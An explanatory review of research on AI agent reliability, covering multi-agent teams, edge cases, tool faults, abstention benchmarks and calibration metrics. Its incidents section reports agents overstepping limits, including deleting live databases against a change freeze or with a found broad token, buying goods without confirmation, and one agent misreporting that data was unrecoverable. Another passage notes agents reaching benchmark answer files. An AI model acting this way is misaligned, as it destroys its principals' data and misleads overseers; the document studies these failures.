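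Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with teams of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Team members worked separately and pooled their results, discussed the task with each other, reported to a coordinator, or both discussed the task and reported to a coordinator. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

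| Type of work | Single agent | Best team | How the best team worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | coordinator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | discussion |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | discussion |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | separate work |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | coordinator and discussion |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | coordinator and discussion |

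Teams did much better on financial analysis because the work is easy to divide, with one agent reading company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent could craft an item in three moves. Teams used much of their budget on messages about who should do what. Agents working separately did worst, at 17%.

The researchers suggest that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where it scored 63%, and the command-line and software tests used 20 tasks each. Choosing the best of four arrangements also makes the teams look slightly better than they are. The paper's finding that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures,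 based on records of the runs, rather than the increase in failed tasks. By the paper's other measure, teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

The largest teams in that study had nine agents and used older models. Since then, OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, using a large number of agents working together. Mathematics suits big teams in one respect: a computer can check a finished proof, so wrong attempts do little harm.

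### Who is responsible for the whole?

A team of agents can complete every part of a job and still produce a dangerous result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data provided made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In the team version, one manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

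Teams of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, produced programs whose sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs produced by a single agent. In a test group with 28 sepsis patients, that is about 17 more missed cases. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the two weakest. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore do little to predict how safely a team of its copies will work.

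A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the teams were partly making a different trade-off rather than simply doing worse, but they did not seem to have chosen it deliberately. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

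A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did reviews by other agents, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought all the teams back to the level of a single agent.

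Agents that work for different people may also need the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios, with either one agent per user or a single coordinator for everyone. In one set, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%, and those that could not message each other achieved 7%. Larger teams also left more of their agents idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

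Clearer instructions alone fixed some of the problems. In a simulated clinic with no free appointments, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Teams running on Opus 5 did both 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the teams reached 95%. This suggests that much of the teams' difficulty came from not knowing what the clinic wanted. It doesn't show that teams are better than the coordinator, which didn't get the extra instructions.

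Other failures were caused by timing. When several people's agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip, one person's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before reading it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts without changes, the agents honoured the request 46% of the time. Letting only a lead agent check out made little difference (47%), but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73%.

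## What are edge cases, and how do agents fail on them?

An edge case is a situation that is rare among an agent's tasks and that the agent either handles poorly or has never faced in a test. A shop that handles 10,000 requests a day will soon receive some unlike any in its tests. Few customers have a one-letter surname, but such names are not an edge case if tests show that the agent handles them correctly. Edge cases also vary by business, so a refund in a foreign currency may be an edge case for a local shop but is everyday work for an airline.

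### Four kinds of edge case

| Kind | Example for a refund agent | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual request | A customer wants to return three glasses from a set of six because those three arrived broken | Find the rule for partial returns, or pass the case to staff |
| Unusual state of the tools or data | The payment service times out after it has already paid the refund | Check whether the payment went through before trying again |
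| Unusual combination of ordinary things | A customer paid partly by gift card, used a discount code and received the order in two parcels | Work out how the rules for each apply together |
| Request outside the agent's remit | A customer asks whether a heater that smells of burning is safe to use | Decline to judge, and direct her to someone who can |

An agent can see an unusual request in the customer's message, but it may not be able to detect an unusual state of the tools, because a failed payment and a successful one can produce the same timeout. An agent that has passed separate tests on gift cards, discounts and split deliveries can still fail on an order that combines them. When a request falls outside the agent's remit, trying to complete it is a mistake. A single case can belong to several of these kinds.

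### Why tests contain so few of them

A random test of 115 tasks, the size of τ-bench's retail set, will probably miss a situation that occurs once in 1,000 requests, and combinations are even harder to cover. Suppose an order can be unusual in ten independent ways, each of which affects 5% of orders. About 9% of orders will then be unusual in at least two ways, so the test would include around ten of them. But there are 45 possible pairs, and each occurs in only one order in 400, so the test will miss most of the pairs even though the shop will receive orders with unusual pairs every day.

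People who write tests by hand also tend to favor certain kinds of case. *EDGEGEN* (2026) compares ten hand-picked cases for an airline's customer-service agent with ten that its own software generated. Most of the hand-picked cases were requests that the agent should approve, such as changes to several details of a booking. Half of the generated cases required the agent to refuse something or check a claim first. In one, a customer invents a problem with her flight, and the agent has to check the flight's status before offering her anything.

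Tests that are graded automatically also can't include requests for which the shop has no rule yet. Once developers have corrected the failures that a fixed test reveals, most of the remaining weaknesses are in situations that the test doesn't contain.

### How the task mix changes the success rate

If a share w of cases are rare, and an agent succeeds on a share a of ordinary cases and a share b of rare ones, its overall success rate is

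(1 − w) × a + w × b

Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary cases and 60% of rare ones.

| Rare cases in the mix | Success rate | Failures per 1,000 cases | Failures on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 96% | 39 | 20 |
| 20% | 90% | 96 | 80 |

The agent is the same in every row. If a shop tests it on requests that include 5% rare cases, then uses it where rare cases make up 20%, the shop will see about two and a half times as many failures. The share of rare cases could rise because the shop starts selling abroad, or because its staff handled the awkward requests themselves during the test.

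The table also shows that improvement would help most on rare cases. When 20% of cases are rare, raising success on ordinary cases from 98% to 99% adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, while raising success on rare cases from 60% to 80% adds 4 points.

A shop that records results separately for each kind of case can use the formula to predict the agent's success rate on a different mix. The least certain input is b, which usually comes from little data. If a test of 1,000 requests includes 50 rare ones and the agent gets 30 of them right, its true success rate on rare cases could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. The predicted success rate on a mix with 20% rare cases would then be between about 88% and 93%, even if the figure for ordinary cases were exact.

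### How likely is a case of a new kind?

The formula works only for kinds of case that the shop has seen. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind that has never come up before. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The estimate is

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

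If a pilot handles 2,000 cases and 120 kinds of case came up exactly once, the estimate is 120/2,000, or 6%.

This works because any of the 2,000 cases can be treated as if it came after the other 1,999. It would then have been new if no other case was of the same kind, which is true of exactly 120 of the 2,000. So 6% of the cases would have been new, and the 2,001st case has about the same chance of being new.

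If the shop then handles 10,000 requests a day, about 600 will be of kinds that did not appear in the pilot. Many may be easy, but if the agent succeeds on only 60% of the 600, it will fail on 240 a day, and the pilot's success rate would not have shown this.

The estimate assumes that cases are independent and come at random from an unchanging mix. Thirty identical complaints from one outage would increase the number of cases but not the number of kinds seen once, making the estimate too low. An estimate from a pilot that accepts only simple returns also doesn't apply to a service that accepts everything. Even when the assumptions hold, an estimate based on 120 kinds seen once could be off by one or two percentage points by chance alone.

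The result also depends on how the shop sorts its cases. If staff use only the labels "return" and "exchange", no kind of case will have come up just once, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every differently worded message as its own kind, the estimate will be close to 100%. Each label should be narrow enough that the agent handles all the cases under it in much the same way, and staff should choose the labels before counting. The formula doesn't identify the missing kinds, so testers also try to create them.

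### Rewording requests and breaking tools

One way to create edge cases is to change tasks that an agent already does well. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) does this with 20 short tasks, five each in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. A program checks only the final state of the records, so a reworded request passes if it leads to the same booking as the original.

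The benchmark runs each task twice in every condition to check whether the agent can repeat its success. The conditions differ in how the request is worded and whether the tools work properly. The request appears in its original wording or in one of two changed versions. The lighter version uses synonyms, new date formats and a different order of details, and the heavier one also includes paraphrases, irrelevant information and corrections partway through. The tools either work normally or go wrong on about 17.5% of calls. A faulty call may time out, be rejected because the tool has had too many requests, or return data that is incomplete, old or in a new format.

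Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion also has the model review its failures. Gupta ran each model 480 times and did another 320 runs to compare kinds of fault. The table combines runs with and without faults.

| Model | Original wording | Heavily changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) | 88.1% (141 of 160 runs) |
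| GPT-4o | 95.0% (152 of 160 runs) | 88.8% (142 of 160 runs) |

Rewording increased Gemini's failures from 5 to 19. When Gupta combined rewording with tool faults, Gemini's score fell to 84%. Agents were also less reliable on some kinds of work. With working tools, ReAct agents completed every scheduling task but succeeded in only 87.5% of travel runs, and they succeeded in both runs on only 75% of travel tasks.

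The benchmark's other comparisons are less certain. When tested with different faults, agents passed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial data, 77 with a mixture and 75 when tools refused excess requests. Gupta concludes that refusals do the most harm, but they led to only two more failures than the mixture. ReAct passed 72 runs on heavily reworded requests and Reflexion passed 69. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults, compared with 35 of 52 for Reflexion, but that difference could still be due to chance. The paper claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest drop in its overall results is only about 13 points.

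Ordinary rewording caused trouble even on easy tasks, while timeouts caused little. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar contrast in newer models. A timeout is easy to detect, and trying again often works.

Tool faults do more damage when they are frequent or hard to see. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made up to 40% of tool calls go wrong, with at most five random faults per conversation. Some faults produced an error message, while others silently returned old, incomplete or false data. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the stronger models, fell from 91% to 71% on telecom tasks and from 65% to 56% on retail tasks. The test was deliberately harsh and used older models that anyone can download, so these figures do not predict how a leading agent with well-run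 tools would perform.

Agents can learn to cope better with broken tools. Chen and colleagues gave a small model notes on which tools could replace each other and how often recovery had worked after each type of error. Its success rate with faulty tools rose from 20% to 37%, and to 41% after further training. Its success rate with working tools was about 64%, so the notes and training recovered nearly half of the loss caused by the faults.

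Testing faults one at a time isn't enough either. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) finds that the weaker of an agent's results on two separate faults doesn't predict how it performs when both occur together. To learn how an agent handles an incomplete order record during a payment outage, a tester has to test both at once.

### When the information is wrong or out of date

An agent may also receive bad information from sources other than its tools. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered either the user's request, the written procedures, notes from earlier in the conversation, or the tool descriptions. For each of these four, they removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or replaced something true with something false, which gave 12 kinds of change.

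They tested ten models on 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and on 25 from Toolathlon, the set of office and technical tasks that Lee also used. Each model tried every task unchanged and then with each of the 12 changes. The banking, consulting and law tasks give partial credit, so their scores are not directly comparable with the Toolathlon scores.

| Model | Professional tasks, unchanged | Professional tasks, changed | Toolathlon, unchanged | Toolathlon, changed |
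|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5% | 80.6% | 34.0% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 68.2% | 32.0% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 21.4% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 18.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on unchanged professional tasks but lost nearly half of it when the information got worse. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models tested, this could be chance. A model that coped well on one set of tasks did not reliably cope well on the other, so a firm can't assume that robustness in legal work carries over to office software.

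On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful change. The agent could still succeed, but only by asking for the missing detail. On the professional tasks, several kinds of change were about equally harmful, with false procedures slightly worse than the rest.

Small errors in an agent's tools could lower its success rate more than large ones. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool (for example, that it could read only certain types of file) lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a wrong description still runs and produces no error. Each of these comparisons involved only about 20 cases.

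Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the unchanged task but failed on the changed one. In 27, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer. Because all 30 runs were failures, we can't tell from them how often the model notices bad information and recovers. Some might have failed even without the change, since 20 of the 30 were on Toolathlon, where repeat attempts at an unchanged task often fail.

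Information also becomes wrong when a business changes its rules. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle customer tickets for an invented airline whose policies keep changing. Even when the agent had every rule it needed, the share of tickets it resolved fell from about seven in ten to one in three once there were six or more outdated versions among the current rules. That share halved again if the agent missed a decisive detail about the customer. A shop could therefore make its agent less reliable by adding each new returns policy to a folder without removing the old ones.

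Some newer models handle conflicting records much better than others, but a model that is reliable on one kind of awkward record can consistently fail on another that looks similar. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on questions about a company's records. On a question involving conflicting amounts of money, agents answered correctly in 7 of 36 runs. Six of those correct answers came from Claude Fable 5.1, which got the question right in every run. On a question about a signed proposal, Fable 5.1 failed every time, and the only correct answer in 36 runs came from GPT-5.6 Luna.

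### When the agent should stop

Sometimes an agent should refuse a task or ask a question instead of completing it. A test that includes only such tasks would give a perfect score to an agent that always refuses. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but not the other, which has a problem such as a missing detail, conflicting instructions or a failed tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

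Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but the two made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and held back on 65.4% of those it shouldn't have, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude. In a shop, an agent like Gemini would complete more valid refunds without help, while one like Claude would send more valid refunds to staff but make fewer payments it shouldn't.

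Models did best when they lacked a suitable tool, getting both halves right in 67% of pairs on average, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, at 28%. In 74% of the failures on problems that emerged only during a task, the agent had already received a tool result showing the problem and went ahead anyway. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

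The researchers ran each task only once and tested models available by May 2026. Newer models may do better, but progress on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee it. From one version to the next, the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful run had used. They told each model to judge whether the task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5 still attempted 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst model, a small version of Qwen3.5, attempted 73.9%. On tasks from τ-bench, GPT-5.5 attempted 36%. Having one agent plan the work and another carry it out reduced the average rate of attempts across models from 55% to 17.5%. People who checked a sample of the tasks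 found that about 6% were actually possible, which affects the results only slightly.

An agent's answer can look good even when the request is outside its scope. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which a drug-discovery agent received ten out-of-scope questions, such as a request to design a metal-organic framework, a type of porous material. The agent seldom recognised that the questions were out of scope, but the language model that graded its answers still rated them clear and relevant. Ten questions are too few to give a failure rate, but the result suggests that teams that judge an agent by how helpful its replies sound could miss this kind of failure.

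### Failures in real use

Several well-known failures of deployed systems involved edge cases, although the unusual part was often not the user's request.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. The unusual condition was that the freeze on changes existed only as an instruction, while the agent still had permission to alter live data. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but models generate such explanations after the event, and they may not describe the real cause, which nobody outside the company has established. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

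Earlier that year, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him first, although OpenAI had designed it to request confirmation before a purchase. The request was ordinary, but the agent was working in a shopping account that could pay immediately, so one missed confirmation was enough to spend money. It is not publicly known why the check failed or how often it did.

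In 2024, New York City's chatbot for business owners failed on a common question rather than an edge case. Ten journalists asked it whether landlords have to accept housing vouchers and got wrong answers, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A modest test of common questions could have found this failure. The chatbot answered questions and took no actions, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. Nobody has published the share of its answers that were wrong.

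The best-documented case from 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April, a coding agent working on a task in the company's test environment deleted the live database, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to the founder, a single request wiped both the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

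In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion request. The token covered everything in the account because the process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. The agent also used an older interface that deleted data immediately, while Railway's website delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. A broad token, an old interface and a routine problem in a test environment are fairly ordinary, but together they let one wrong step take down the business. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

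It remains unclear why the agent deleted anything. Futurism cautions that the founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Accounts also differ on the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists significant data loss. Railway reports that it recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

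Similar accidents have happened with newer models. Antipov (2026), in a Russian article titled "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's coming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. In each of these deletions, the agent had access that let it destroy something valuable while doing other work. A developer can find and remove that kind of access without predicting which odd situation will lead an agent to use it.

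### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and incident reports don't reliably provide either number. Cyera, which sells data security products, collected 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without any attacker. If those were all the failures, the rate would be about one in 5,300 over a million runs, or one in 53 million over ten billion runs. There is no public count of how many runs agents with similar access made in the same period.

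The number of failures is also uncertain. A deleted database makes the news, but a firm has little reason to publicise 300 refunds of the wrong amount, and may not have noticed them. If only one serious failure in 100 becomes public, the true rate is 100 times the reported one. How often people report failures probably varies with the size of the loss, the fame of the company and the current interest in AI, so a rise in reports from year to year could be due to more failures per run, more runs or more journalists looking for them.

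The reports are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. One confirmed deletion shows that an agent with a certain kind of access can destroy a live database, and other firms can test for the same conditions. The Princeton researchers recommend a reporting system modelled on aviation's, in which organisations would classify each incident by the aspect of reliability that failed. For anyone to calculate failure rates from those reports, the organisations would also have to publish how many runs their agents made and how they looked for failures.

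## Are more capable agents also more reliable?

More capable agents are more reliable in some respects but not in others. They break fewer rules and estimate more accurately how often they succeed. They are not consistently better at handling reworded requests or recognising which of their answers are wrong.

The fullest evidence comes from the Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues, who measured the four aspects of reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in success rates brought only small gains in reliability. Some of their measurements support this strongly, but others rise with the success rate because of how the researchers calculate them.

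### How the study worked

The agents worked through two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions for a general assistant require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People usually answer more than 90% of them correctly. The other tasks were the 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench that had passed an outside check for errors.

Each agent attempted each task five times with nothing changed, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword every task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. In other runs they made tools fail, or changed the format of the data so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read each run's record and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each violation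 was.

The main measurements all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measurement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs at a task that pass |
| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost or time divided by its average |
| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 |
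| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among answers with similar confidence |
| Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Rule-following | Share of tasks with no violation |
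| Severity | 1 minus the average seriousness of violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

An agent that passes four of five runs at a task has an outcome consistency of 0.36 on that task, and one that passes three of five has 0.04. An agent that passes all five runs or fails all five scores 1, because the outcome is the same each time.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report rule-following and severity separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, questions the equal weights. A bank would care far more about wrong payments than about variable running costs, while a research team might have the opposite priorities.

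### What the agents did well and badly

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. Agents chose much the same kinds of action on each attempt but often took them in a different order. Their use of time and money also varied, typically by a fifth to two-fifths of the average for the same task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

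Agents handled faulty tools well, and eight of the 15 got a perfect score, but the test exposed them to few faults. The testing software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, then retried each of these up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An agent would therefore see a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), based on the code in the paper's appendix. In a run with ten tool calls, it would have an 81% chance of seeing none. Nine in ten of the faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and error messages, which agents handled well in ReliabilityBench too. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents handle tools that fail often or return wrong data without warning.

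Rewording reduced success more, with robustness scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes when users wrote casually. Most leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On an open-ended question, the same misreading can lead the agent to a different web search and affect everything it does afterwards.

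The rewordings may even have been too easy. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out.

The most recent models broke far fewer rules. Across all 15 agents, the share of tasks with a violation ranged from 1% to 33%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks. The remaining violations were not always minor. The paper describes most as low to moderate in severity, but on the tracker the average violation was medium or worse for ten of the 15 agents. For an agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, that average is based on very few cases. The severity ratings also depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model.

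### How far to trust the trend

Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than the models they replaced but were no more reliable.

Whether the overall improvement counts as "small" depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker succeeded at 17% of tasks but had an overall reliability score of 0.69, while the highest score was 0.87. An agent that fails most tasks can get a high score for consistency, because it keeps failing the same ones, and for robustness, because that score compares it only with its own normal performance. The scores therefore had little room to rise, and the difference of 0.18 is more than half the distance from the lowest score to a perfect score.

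In a blog post about the first version of the study, which covered 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that reliability was not necessarily improving slowly, even though accuracy was improving faster. If the trend at that time had continued in a straight line, agents would have reached perfect reliability in three years. The researchers doubted that it would, because they expected going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

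The quality of the tests also affected the results. When the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, predictability and rule-following improved for almost every agent. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

The researchers found that agents taking the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the correct answer, and that some went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. In the final version of the study, the researchers blocked access to both.

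The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results. With 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the success rate. Running the agents at temperature 0 may also make them look more consistent than they are in products that use other settings.

As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. Its trend ends with models from spring 2026, so newer models may not follow it.

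### Does high accuracy force an agent to be consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues wrote that they designed their reliability measures so that scores would not automatically rise with accuracy. One of these measures, outcome consistency, does not meet this aim when success rates are high.

If an agent's success rate over all tasks is P, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2P − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. Consistency reaches that minimum when the agent has the same chance of success at every task.

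| Success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

With five runs per task, the minimum at 95% is slightly higher (0.84) because an agent can pass a task in 80% or 100% of runs but not 95%.

In the first version of the study, the researchers tried to avoid this link by dividing each task's variation between runs by the maximum possible at that task's success rate. But when runs can only pass or fail, the success rate p fixes the variation at p(1 − p), so the ratio could not distinguish between tasks with mixed results. They also used an estimate of variation that was too large for this purpose, by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. As a result, the formula gave a negative number for every task with mixed results, and the software replaced it with zero, so a task that an agent passed four times out of five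 got the same score as one it passed three times out of five.

Four readers pointed out the mistake. The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate p, which gives (2p − 1)². This produces a sensible scale for each task but makes the average depend on accuracy.

One way to remove the link is to divide the average variation within tasks by P(1 − P), its maximum when the agent's overall success rate is P, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that fails at random would then score 0 at any success rate, and one that always fails the same tasks would score 1.

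### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

The minimum is relevant to an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss in an appendix. The objection is that perhaps researchers should just make models more capable and let reliability follow, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can accurately report complete confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is correct only at perfect accuracy, and "practically vacuous" for current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictable their failures are, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox.

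The objection has some force even for imperfect agents, though. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a set of tasks must be fairly consistent on them, even if its developers didn't aim for consistency. Agents may already be close to that level on narrow jobs such as simple returns.

But a high consistency score doesn't make the remaining failures easy to manage. At a 99% success rate, a refund agent that fails only on gift-card orders has an outcome consistency of 1.00, and one that fails at random has 0.96. Despite the small difference in scores, a shop can plan only for the first agent's failures, by sending gift-card orders to its staff instead.

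High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a minimum score on most of the other measurements. An agent that gets 95% of requests right in their standard wording could still do badly when customers phrase them differently. It could reach the right result while skipping an identity check, or do serious damage in the few cases where it fails. The case for measuring these aspects separately is therefore stronger than it is for consistency.

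### Do agents know when they are wrong?

A shop could tolerate many errors if the agent flagged the cases it was unsure about. The study found that newer models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, has generally improved on the airline tasks but has stayed flat or worsened on GAIA.

Some of the gain in calibration would have happened even if agents had not become better at judging their own chances of success. An agent that reports 90% confidence in everything it does becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises toward 90%.

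| Success rate | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

As the agent gets more tasks right, its unchanging confidence gets closer to its actual success rate. Both scores rise steeply, but its confidence still doesn't help identify its errors. The Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, so going from 20% to 80% of tasks right would add 0.16 to the agent's overall score. The difference between the least and most reliable agents on the Princeton tracker is 0.18, and about three-quarters of it comes from the Brier score.

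This weakens both sides of the argument. Overall reliability follows the success rate closely across the 15 agents, but partly for a reason that would not help users. If some of the rise in reliability is automatic, the improvement users would notice may be even smaller than the researchers report.

Some of the improvement is real. The agent at the top of the tracker succeeded on 75% of tasks and had a calibration of 0.93, better than the 0.85 it would have got by always reporting 90% confidence. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently less confident than its results justified. An underconfident agent would send too many cases to staff, which takes up their time but is safer than sending too few.

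The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, had a fairly good calibration score of 0.80, but its discrimination score was only 0.54, when guessing would give about 0.5. If a shop's staff checked the half of cases in which the agent was least confident, they would catch only slightly more errors than if they checked a random half.

All the agents were overconfident on the airline tasks. For most models, leaving out the tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate no more than leaving out tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These comparisons are imprecise because there were few airline tasks and few failures among them.

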